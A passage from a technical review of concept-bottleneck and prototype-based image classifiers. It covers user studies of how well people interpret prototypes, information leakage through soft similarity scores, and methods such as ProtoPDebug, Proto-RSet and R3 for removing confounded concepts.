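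The typical score was between 71 and 86, depending on the network. This is encouraging, but a score of 50 only marks the feature's average response, and someone who ignored the examples and clicked on the most prominent object might score above 50. The scores also depend on the heat maps, and fell to between 58 and 74 when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with maps from a different method.

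The network with the highest score had learned only to classify labelled photographs. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. Networks whose features responded to small areas of an image tended to be easier to read, perhaps because a small area gives people something definite to look at. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind among single units. If the pattern holds, a texture that runs through a whole mammogram would be especially hard to learn from examples.

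Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. The typical score was about 0.26, roughly halfway between the 0.19 expected for a mismatched description and the highest scores, around 0.35.

Like the ratings of Guide Labs' labels, this measure shows only whether a description fits the strongest examples. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly establish whether the description captures the feature.

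A stricter test is whether someone can use the description to predict new cases. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read descriptions of 50 language-model features. For each feature, they picked which of two texts with similar meanings activated it strongly, when the other didn't activate it at all. They averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, where guessing would give 25. Because the texts were so similar, a vague description wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. A language model wrote these descriptions, but the same test would work for descriptions that people write.

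### Seeing the resemblance that a prototype network sees

*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the image parts that prototype networks treat as similar also look similar to people. (Sunnie Kim is not the Been Kim who introduced CAVs.) It reported 19 studies of four kinds of explanation, with 50 people in each study. For two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, participants rated how similar each prototype looked to the part of the bird that the network had matched with it.

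People's ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. A negative value seems to mean agreement here, because the best match has rank 1. Neither ProtoPNet correlation was significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that people's judgments of similarity differ from the network's scores. But the p-values imply that each correlation came from about ten points, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement, though the evidence against ProtoTree is stronger.

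Showing more patches for each prototype seems to help. Ma and colleagues tested this with two groups of about 50 people. For each of ten photographs, participants saw explanations for a network's top two species and guessed which one the network had predicted. The group that saw several patches per prototype, from ProtoConcepts, got 62.1% right, while the group that saw one patch, from ProtoPNet, got 51.5%, which is not significantly better than chance.

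The difference between the groups was significant (p = .003), but with only ten photographs it may depend partly on which ones Ma and colleagues chose. People who saw several patches were still wrong almost 40% of the time. The task is hard because the top two species often look alike, and *ProDG* (2026) also reports that people were less accurate with explanations of birds than of everyday objects. The task also tests whether people can tell which explanation is more convincing, which they could do by comparing whole birds, without working out what any prototype responds to.

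### Spotting a wrong answer

In another part of HIVE, participants saw a bird and the network's explanation for its answer, without species names, and judged whether the answer was right. In a separate task, they saw explanations for four species and picked the correct one. The table includes GradCAM, a method that explains an ordinary network's answers with heat maps.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | GradCAM |
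|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Wrong answers that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| Correct species picked out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat. If half of the model's answers had been wrong, people would have correctly judged whether an answer was right about 60% of the time. But an overseer relying on these judgements would miss more than half of the errors. ProtoTree's explanations made almost no difference, although participants could easily follow a simple decision tree.

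The last row may make prototypes look more useful than they are. For the two prototype networks, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the correct species was always the one it predicted. For GradCAM, they also used photographs that the network had misclassified, and people's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 26.4% on those, about the same as guessing. An overseer most needs help when the network is wrong. Prototypes might do better than GradCAM in those cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

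*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the networks' similarity scores and grouping prototypes by species, which is not how many of these networks reach an answer. These choices did make the test less realistic, but people who saw the scores could have found the network's answer by adding them up, without looking at the birds.

### Confidence without accuracy

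Participants in HIVE seem to have overestimated how well they understood the explanations. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.8 after the task, close to "good", and 3.5 after learning how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. On average, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. People may therefore give up accuracy for explanations that don't help them much in catching errors.

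However, HIVE doesn't show that the explanations raised anyone's trust. It had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. Some participants might have believed most answers even without explanations.

Colin and colleagues offer more direct evidence that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has read a concept correctly. Average confidence in the descriptions varied little between networks, from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5. It was highest for DINOv2, a general-purpose network, even though people located its features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. The examples apparently gave many people clear but differing impressions of the concept.

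Examples don't always have this effect. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who predicted how a program would drive in a racing game. One group saw prototype images from the program, and the other read only that it had learned from millions of simulations. The prototype group was better at anticipating failures but reported no more confidence overall. An overseer should hope for this result, and we can recognise it only because the study had a comparison group and measured confidence separately from accuracy.

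Studies that report only people's impressions can't distinguish these outcomes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 people whether each feature was interpretable, and they could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". A feature could get a "yes" from everyone even if they all had different concepts in mind. *EPIC* (2025) did better by asking people to judge a network's answers, and reports that they tended to accept the correct ones. That alone doesn't show that they could tell correct answers from wrong ones, because people in HIVE accepted most of both.

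### Noticing that a concept is wrong

Far fewer studies test whether people notice a bad concept. The easiest fault to notice is inconsistency, such as a prototype that matches wings in some photographs and twigs in others. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated how consistent the pictures for each prototype looked and gave its method higher ratings than PIP-Net. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a study in which people decided whether a prototype was inconsistent and, if so, sorted its patches into two concepts.

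Consistency ratings can't reveal a fault that the pictures don't show, such as the reliance on compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Pictures that all show the same confound, such as water, may also get a high rating because they are consistent with each other.

People can spot a confound if they ask what the pictures have in common and whether it should matter. In *Tell me why*, people sorted 50 images for each prototype into categories. The images were a random sample of those in which the prototype had influenced the answer, which avoided the bias of showing only the strongest matches. All 50 images for one prototype fitted "breast", and 82% of those for another fitted "human". A third prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature, which has nothing to do with the bird.

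That was a useful discovery, but text is easy to see and obviously irrelevant. The study doesn't tell us how many less obvious confounds people missed. To measure that, researchers would have to know in advance which concepts were faulty, for example by planting a confound in the training data as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and then see how many people found it. (Studies in which people remove faulty prototypes come closer, since people have to notice a fault before they can remove it.)

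### Concepts that nobody could name

None of these experiments was designed to use concepts that participants could recognise but not name, though some probably included a few by accident. Borowski and colleagues report that the hardest units often had varied examples or didn't correspond to any human concept, and that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly. Nobody asked those participants to describe what they had recognised, so we don't know whether they had a name for it.

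People can be tested on a concept without putting it into words. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), people saw a cluster of 24 images that activated part of a network at one extreme, and chose which of two other clusters matched it. The people who sorted patches in *Personalized Interpretability* likewise had only the names A and B for the two concepts. Tasks like these would suit mammograms, where a prototype might show a type of tissue that is hard to describe and has no name, as Ma and colleagues point out. The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are a closer case, but they were experts studying their own subject.

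Colin and colleagues come nearest to separating recognition from description. They found some features that people located well but described badly, and these features could be tacit or unnamed concepts. But CLIP scored the descriptions, and it might give a low score to a good description of a feature it doesn't represent well.

A better test would have one person learn a concept from examples and describe it to a second person, who would see only the description. If the first person then predicted new cases much more accurately than the second, she would probably have learned something she couldn't put into words.

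## Does a layer of similarity scores still limit what the model can use?

If the scores contain information beyond what the concepts mean, they can mislead even an overseer who reads every concept correctly. This leakage weakens the bottleneck's limit on what the model can use, even when the concepts have names, and similarity scores can weaken that limit further.

### What a soft score gives away

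Most CBMs use soft concepts instead of hard ones. Soft concepts are numbers, such as a 0.83 probability that a breast is striped. In Koh and colleagues' joint model, these numbers could carry hidden information because training adjusted them to help identify the species. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the concepts first, without regard to the answer, isn't enough to prevent this.

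Researchers trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a last step to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The last step should have done no better than guessing, but it got 69% right.

This is possible because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score, although neither is a 4. The last step can learn which of these small differences go with odd digits.

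The concepts don't have to mean anything. In a second test, each concept was a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, and an image had the concept if it fell on a given side. The table shows how often the last step correctly told odd digits from even ones.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
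| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all 784 pixels got 99% right, so 100 meaningless soft scores preserved most of the information needed for the task. Hard values preserved less, but still far more than we might expect from random concepts.

### Measuring the surplus

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For each concept they compute

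leakage = (information in the score about the answer − information in the true label about the answer) / uncertainty about the answer

and count negative results as zero. A second measure does the same for the information that concepts carry about each other.

Suppose two species, A and B, are equally common, and half the birds of each have striped breasts. The true label for "striped" then gives no information about the species. But suppose the network scores striped birds 0.9 if they are A and 0.8 if they are B, and plain birds 0.1 if they are A and 0.2 if they are B. Every score rounds to the correct label, yet the exact score always identifies the species, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Even a last step that answered "A" when the score was above 0.85 and "B" otherwise would get 75% right.

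Leakage can be just as hard to detect in real networks. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on computer-generated shapes in the same way, except that the second gave the concepts a tenth as much weight in training. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the soft concept scores with the true values, the first network's answers stayed perfect, but the second's accuracy fell 67 points short of what the true concepts allow. Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

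*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to more recent designs. On news articles with pictures, average leakage was 0.39 for a jointly trained bottleneck and 0.03 for one whose last step had learned from reference concept values. However, those reference values were similarity scores computed by other networks, so any extra information they carried counted as part of the concept. The low figure shows that the bottleneck added little to the reference values, but does not rule out leakage already present in them.

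### Recovering an embedding from distances

Labels push the score of a named concept towards 0 or 1, which removes some of the extra information the score can carry. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' examples, the answer could be predicted with 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts and 95.9% from unrestricted concept scores. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced the latter to 89.5%. The distance to a learned prototype has no label to push it in this way.

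With enough prototypes, exact distances reveal the whole embedding. The derivation here is our own, though satellite navigation finds a position from distances in much the same way. Suppose an embedding x has n numbers, and we know its distances to n + 1 prototypes. For the first two, p₀ and p₁,

(distance to p₀)² = x · x − 2 p₀ · x + p₀ · p₀

(distance to p₁)² = x · x − 2 p₁ · x + p₁ · p₁

Both contain x · x, so it disappears when we subtract the first from the second:

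difference = 2 (p₀ − p₁) · x + p₁ · p₁ − p₀ · p₀

This is a linear equation in x. Comparing p₀ with each of the other prototypes gives n such equations, which is enough to find all n numbers. This works if the prototypes are in general position, which in a plane means that the three don't lie on one line.

For example, suppose the prototypes are at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and a new case has the embedding (x, y). Its squared distances to the prototypes are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.45. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.65 − 0.25 = 1 − 2x, so x = 0.3. Subtracting the first from the third gives 0.45 − 0.25 = 1 − 2y, so y = 0.4. The three distances therefore determine the full embedding, (0.3, 0.4).

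ProtoPNet's logarithm removes no information, because each similarity corresponds to exactly one distance. CAV scores along n independent directions also determine an n-dimensional embedding.

A simple last step can exploit this. In our example,

first number = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.3

which is a weighted sum of two squared distances plus a constant. Suppose that the first number records whether there is water in the photograph. The model could then detect water by giving one prototype a positive weight and another a negative weight, even if their pictures show a wing and a beak. With n + 1 prototypes in general position, a weighted sum of squared distances can reproduce any weighted sum of the embedding's own numbers. A last step of that kind can therefore do everything it could have done without the bottleneck.

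Part-prototype networks reveal less, because they keep only the best match for each prototype over all the patches. Suppose each of ProtoPNet's 49 patches has an embedding of 128 numbers, which makes 6,272 for the photograph. Its 2,000 scores can't in general determine them all, and the last step doesn't know which scores came from the same patch. If 129 prototypes all matched one patch best, and we knew this, we could recover that patch's embedding but not the whole image. (Small errors in the distances also matter more when the prototypes lie close together.)

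The model also has to learn to use this information during training, and it may not. Debole and colleagues tested for leakage by predicting the answer from the concepts least related to it, first from their true labels and then from the model's scores. They tested two bottlenecks that rely on CLIP's similarity between a picture and a phrase. On computer-generated shapes, their leakage scores were 0.81 and 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a standard CBM. The difference was much smaller on faces, and on birds both scored 0.01, below the standard CBM's 0.10.

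The labels may partly explain the bird result. When Parisini and colleagues gave a classifier the true values of all 112 attributes, it identified every species correctly, which leaves less room for a surplus. Still, similarity scores evidently don't always leak more in practice. Parisini and colleagues suspect that the geometry of CLIP's embeddings helps models that use these scores reach their answers, and recommend testing this on data with true concept labels.

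### What a tighter bottleneck costs

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on data whose concepts were deliberately unrelated to the answer. Accuracy stayed high with soft scores but fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. A model that computes similarity scores can apply the same remedy by passing on only the identity of the nearest example, as the *Neural Concept Binder* does with its symbols.

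The limit also depends on the number of concepts. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible patterns, in principle enough to separate 200 species, so 2,000 hard prototypes would barely limit the model. Using few concepts and making them hard restricts the model much more than doing either alone.

Debole and colleagues cite evidence that sparse weights, most of which are zero, reduce leakage. But in our example, two distances were enough to reveal the first number, which could be the confound, so sparsity may help an overseer trace a leak more than it helps prevent one.

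These restrictions lower accuracy slightly when the concepts cover the task and much more when they don't. When Moreau and colleagues trained the last step on reference concept values, accuracy on the news articles was 97.3%, against 98.5% without a bottleneck. On 15 species of bird it was 66.2%, against 91.3%. Their own method penalises leakage during training, which on the news articles cut leakage by 73% and accuracy by only 0.2 points. Together with a more flexible last step, it reached 79.3% on the birds. This is probably the best trade-off of these, but the penalty needs reference values for every concept.

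Another possibility is a side channel, an extra route around the concepts like the remainder in Guide Labs' language model. Moreau and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez in which a side channel carries information the concepts miss, so that this information is less likely to leak through the concepts. The overseer has to accept that part of every answer may come from outside the bottleneck.

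In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that information leakage is often worth accepting, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be too inaccurate to be useful. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%.

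He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of a concept that a correction changes. To encourage this, he also trained the model to answer correctly when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true values. The resulting model responded well to corrections. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five largest weights were on the same attributes as in the CBM without a side channel. Two separately trained CBMs without side channels shared 4.5, and a model with a side channel but without the extra training shared only 2.0 with them.

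This is good evidence that the named concepts still matter, but not that they are enough to explain the answer. An overseer who left scenery off her list of concepts can't tell whether water is influencing the other 500 numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. They are the main concern for an overseer who wanted a bottleneck to exclude water.

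Responding well to corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which give each concept one vector for "present" and another for "absent". Correcting a concept switches the model to the correct vector. When these models are trained with corrections, they can learn to put more information about the answer into the correct vector. A correction then improves the answer partly by supplying that extra information, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues found this in two of five datasets.

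An incomplete vocabulary may also reduce accuracy less than the strict CBM's 47.6% suggests. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy using the true values of 22 bird attributes, though with a more flexible last step. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from mistakes in predicting the concepts, which better training or an overseer's corrections could reduce.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage of extra information about the answer if the concepts are insufficient and the leakage is well controlled, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. This distinction is hard to apply to prototypes because nobody has determined how much they should overlap.

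### Leakage when there is no label

These leakage measures all need true labels for each concept, and a concept defined by examples may have labels only for those examples. If we defined the concept as whatever its score responds to, leakage would be zero by definition, however much information the score carried.

For a tacit concept, a panel's ratings of new cases can take the place of labels. We could then measure how much more the network's score reveals about the answer than the ratings do. Gandomkar and colleagues' results suggest that the panel would have to be fairly large, because random errors make individual ratings less informative, and we would mistake that difference for leakage in the network. For an unnamed concept, people could first agree on a description and then use it to label cases.

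We can also compare a score with what its example pictures show. If a change that people can't see alters the score, the score carries information that the pictures don't show. Hoffmann and colleagues found such information in their compression test, and re-encoded prototypes are an attempt to keep it out of the score.

For an inaccessible concept, people can't supply the labels or judge which changes should matter. An overseer can still limit the total information the layer carries by using few concepts and giving them hard values. Avoiding leakage isn't enough here, because the concepts themselves can carry a lot of information that nobody understands. For example, the hard values of Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy. None of this was leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition, because the labels already carried the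 information.

### When the concepts carry too little

Completeness concerns the opposite fault. Espinosa Zarlenga, following a 2020 paper by Yeh and colleagues, calls a set of concepts complete if the input adds almost nothing about the answer once we know the concepts. A simple way to score this is

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy from the full input − accuracy from guessing)

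For Moreau and colleagues' 15 species, guessing would give about 7%, so the independently trained bottleneck's completeness is about 70%.

Incomplete concepts also encourage leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts, so the network may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

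A high completeness score is therefore reassuring only if we know what produced it. The 100 random soft concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues tested would score about 87%. We derived that distances to n + 1 prototypes are complete for anything the embedding contains, whatever the prototypes look like. An overseer should calculate completeness from people's labels or ratings as well as from the network's scores. If completeness is much higher with the network's scores, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or that an expert may need to refine them.

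## Can people correct a concept that is shown only by examples?

An expert can refine a named concept by rewriting its definition and asking people to label the images again. If the concept is only a set of pictures, she has to correct it through the pictures. She doesn't have to describe anything, but her correction is also a set of examples, so a network can generalise from it in ways she didn't intend.

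### Corrections that need no words

Suppose a prototype is supposed to respond to the streaked breast of a sparrow. An overseer could correct it in several ways.

| Correction | When she might use it | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prototype | It responds to reeds | The last step ignores its score |
| Keep the prototype | It finds the breast every time | Further training tries to preserve it |
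| Mark a false match | It finds a twig in one photograph | Training pushes prototypes away from that twig |
| Add or drop exemplars | Its stored examples include a plain breast | The concept's boundary moves |
| Merge two concepts | Another prototype responds to the same streaks | Both sets of examples share one score |

The *Neural Concept Binder* lets people add, drop and merge examples without retraining, though only programs made the edits in its tests. In a prototype-grounded concept model, deleting a picture from the concept table has a similar effect.

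People can also correct a concept by supplying new pairs of images. In *Interactive Disentanglement* (2022), Wolfgang Stammer, Marius Memmel and colleagues train a network on pairs that share a property, such as two objects of the same colour. The network swaps the parts of the two embeddings that should hold this property, then tries to redraw both images. It can redraw them well only if those parts hold the shared property and little else. If a concept mixed colour with shape, a person could show more pairs with the same colour and different shapes, without naming either property. But the images in the paper showed simple geometric objects, and finding two mammograms that share one texture and nothing else would be much harder.

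### Forbidding a patch

It is easy to remove a prototype from a finished network by setting its weights to zero. But if water helps to identify a species in the training photographs, further training may simply produce another water prototype. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, try to prevent this with a method called ProtoPDebug, which works in rounds:

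1. For each prototype, show a person the training photographs that it matches most strongly, and highlight the matching area.
2. If the area looks like a confound, cut out the box around it and add its embedding to a forbidden set, either for one species or for all of them.
3. If the prototype looks especially good, add its cut-out to a valid set.
4. Train the network further, with an extra loss for each set.
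5. Start again, and stop when nobody finds a confound.

For each species, the two losses are

forgetting loss = similarity of the most similar pair of prototype and forbidden cut-out

remembering loss = −(similarity of the least similar pair of prototype and valid cut-out)

and training lowers the average of each over all species.

In an invented example, a species has two prototypes. The overseer forbids a cut-out of water and approves a cut-out of the bird's head.

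| | Similarity to the water | Similarity to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Training pushes prototype 1 away from the water to lower the forgetting loss, which is 4.6, and pulls it towards the head to lower the remembering loss, which is −0.5. This removes the confound, but it could leave the species with two head prototypes. The remembering loss is lowest when every prototype resembles every approved cut-out, so approving too many examples might make the prototypes less varied.

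In a controlled test with five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues pasted coloured squares onto the training photographs of three species, a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. With one forbidden cut-out per colour, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. IAIA-BL, which learns from areas that people mark, did worse, even with every training photograph marked. One cut-out per colour was probably enough because squares of the same colour look alike. ProtoPDebug still sometimes relied on water, which nobody had forbidden.

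The next test used confounds that were already in the photographs of five bird species, whose backgrounds misled ProtoPNet badly. In each round, ten new laypeople judged whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only the background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. ProtoPDebug counted a patch as a confound if 80% of them called it background. The network used branches and sky at first, then used the sea for one species after the first corrections. After two rounds, people accepted every prototype.

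These corrections raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with misses and false alarms. About four-fifths of the gain came from two of the five species. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%.

F1 for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Earlier research had shown that a network trained on these images relied heavily on how they had been taken and annotated. Bontempelli and colleagues collected the feedback within their own lab because the laypeople had agreed so well about the birds. But most people can tell a bird from a branch, so agreement about birds is little evidence that people would agree about which part of a lung matters.

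Bontempelli and colleagues also acknowledge that corrections may be difficult if people can't understand the concepts. They say projection helps by tying each prototype to a real image part. But they switched projection off in their experiments because it tended to pull prototypes towards confounds.

### Choosing among equally good models

Retraining can take hours and may not remove the confound. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by finding many good models in advance. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that do a task about equally well in different ways. The paper's method, Proto-RSet, keeps the network and its prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the last step, where each prototype has a single weight, for its own species.

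Proto-RSet usually accepts any weights whose loss is at most 10% above the minimum. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the weights, so the acceptable weights roughly fill an ellipse if there are two prototypes and an ellipsoid if there are more. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a plane (or a line, if there are only two prototypes). The acceptable models without that prototype are where the plane cuts through the ellipsoid.

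For example, suppose the best weights are 3 for prototype A and 2 for prototype B, and

loss = 0.50 + 0.02a² + 0.03ab + 0.02b²

where a and b are the changes from those weights. The limit is 0.55. If we set B's weight to zero and change nothing else, the loss is 0.58, which is too high. But if we also raise A's weight to 4.5, the loss is 0.535, so we can remove B. We can't remove A, because the loss without it is at least 0.579, whatever weight we give B. The line where A's weight is zero misses the ellipse completely.

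Removing one prototype can make the model rely much more on another. When Donnelly and colleagues removed a prototype of the least auklet, a seabird, the weight of another prototype rose from 5.0 to 9.0. An overseer should recheck the prototypes she kept, since one that seemed unimportant may now determine the model's answer.

Proto-RSet takes less than 20 minutes to prepare once a ProtoPNet exists, and removing a prototype then takes a few seconds at most. This is fast enough for a person to remove one, look at the result and try something else.

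### What 31 people removed

To test this with people, Donnelly and colleagues pasted a coloured square onto every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species. The trained network had 1,509 prototypes. Participants from a crowdsourcing site had to remove, as quickly as possible, every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Donnelly and colleagues analysed the results of 31 people, who removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each, and then applied each person's removals with three other methods.

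| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 | 10.4 |
| Setting weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 | 2.9 |
| Setting weights to zero, then retraining the last step | 8.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. Its advantage over retraining only the last step is that removed prototypes stay removed, while retraining can give them back some of their weight. Retraining was almost as accurate and took only six minutes longer.

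The participants' performance is less impressive. They took 33.6 minutes on average to produce a corrected model, so most of the time went on looking at prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues describe the average of 80.8 prototypes removed as confounded, but they found only 27 clearly confounded prototypes when they inspected the network themselves. The average participant therefore removed at least 53 others. Some of these may have responded partly to a square, but others were probably removed by mistake.

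The 31 were also a selected group. Donnelly and colleagues excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished, for either finding no more than two of the 27 or removing more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless participants from an online study, but it requires knowing where the squares are. A hospital screening its overseers this way would first have to know which prototypes were wrong.

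Removing the confounded prototypes didn't raise accuracy, although the photographs used to measure it had no squares. Proto-RSet can stop the last step from using a prototype, but it can't train the rest of the network to recognize anything new about birds. It also doesn't find confounds that people miss. After one participant removed all 27 clearly confounded prototypes, seven others that focused mostly on squares remained. With the same feedback, ProtoPDebug left 21 such prototypes.

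### When a prototype cannot be removed

Donnelly and colleagues also corrected a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. When they removed nine of these, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet then indicated that every acceptable model needed the tenth. When they removed all 10 anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

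Such a warning is useful because the overseer learns from it that much of the network's performance depends on something she distrusts. Without it, she might have deployed a much worse model. Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as a way to identify unreasonable changes.

But a change that raises the loss a lot can still be reasonable. The warning depends on the loss on the training data, where a confound helps the network by definition. The more the network relies on a confound, the more removing it raises the loss, and the more likely Proto-RSet is to rule the removal out. In the bird study, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit on the loss from 10% to 20% above the minimum because they knew that the training data contained squares. An overseer who only suspects a confound wouldn't know how far to raise the limit.

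For the same reason, the fall in accuracy to 57.9% isn't decisive. If the test images share the confound, the original 70.4% is higher than the network would score elsewhere, and some of the lost accuracy came from the confound. Checking this would require images from another clinic.

Donnelly and colleagues' follow-up shows that the tenth prototype was not essential to the task. They added 25 new prototypes, chosen at random from patches of the training images, and removed nine that focused on the background. They could then remove all ten of the original targets, and the model was exactly as accurate as the one they had started with. The warning therefore meant only that the network needed this prototype when it had no others to use instead.

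A better warning would show how much the loss would rise, include an option to add prototypes, and leave the decision to the overseer. This matters most when the overseer can't explain her objection. A dermatologist who sees a prototype respond to a ruler beside the lesion can insist that rulers are not evidence of cancer, whatever happens to the accuracy. But she will find it hard to hold out against a predicted loss of 12 points if the prototype just looks wrong to her.

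### Rating prototypes

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) ask people to rate each prototype's matches from 1 to 5 instead of choosing whether to keep or remove the prototype. Their method, R3, turns the ratings into pairs and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which match in a pair people would rate higher. R3 needs few ratings because a hundred of them give up to 4,950 pairs. The reward model correctly ranked 90.1% of the pairs it had not seen in training.

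R3 then revises the prototypes in three steps. First, it adjusts those with low predicted ratings by maximising

sum over the species' photographs of [predicted rating / (100 × d² + 1)]

where d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the nearest patch in each photograph. This moves the prototype towards patches that people would probably rate highly. It works only for small improvements, because a prototype of the sky has nothing but sky nearby. R3 therefore replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches from the same species, provided that their predicted ratings are high enough. Finally, it retrains the whole network to fit the new prototypes, since accuracy falls without this step.

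Li and colleagues report that R3 improves ProtoPNet's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. They also propose measuring that quality with the reward model. This is somewhat circular because R3 selects prototypes using the reward model's predicted ratings, so higher ratings don't show that people would find the new prototypes better.

The raters in this study followed written rules. They based their scores on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Li and colleagues say that ratings can vary a lot between people and that clear rules reduce this. Ratings seem well suited to tacit concepts because raters don't have to give reasons, but an expert with a tacit concept has no such rules. The reward model would therefore probably need a large panel of raters, as with radiologists' first impressions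 of mammograms.

Ratings could also remove good concepts. If a network had found a valid sign of disease that no doctor knew about, the prototype's matches would look arbitrary to doctors, they would rate them poorly, and R3 would replace the prototype with a more familiar one.

### What replaces a removed concept

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that a model can still rely on a confound after people remove the confounded concepts and retrain it in the ordinary way. The model classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and its concepts were phrases that CLIP matched with photographs. Before correction, it relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After removal and retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among its most important concepts. The backgrounds still predicted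 the answer, so the retrained model used them through other concepts.

Their method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer predict the answer. First it records how strongly each removed concept responds to every training photograph. It then gives each photograph a weight:

weight = probability that its scores and label come from shuffled data / probability that they come from the real data

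where "shuffled" means that the labels have been dealt out at random. Suppose we have 100 waterbirds, 90 of them over water, and 100 landbirds, 10 of them over water. Shuffling would leave about 50 of each over water. A waterbird over water therefore gets a weight of 50/90, or 0.56, and a waterbird over land gets 50/10, or 5. After weighting, the two backgrounds count equally for each kind of bird, so the background is no longer a clue.

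CBDebug also pastes patches of removed concepts onto some photographs without changing their labels. It mostly chooses photographs with low weights. For example, it might paste a piece of bamboo onto a photograph of a waterbird over water. CBDebug uses only a removed concept's scores and pictures, so the concept doesn't need a name.

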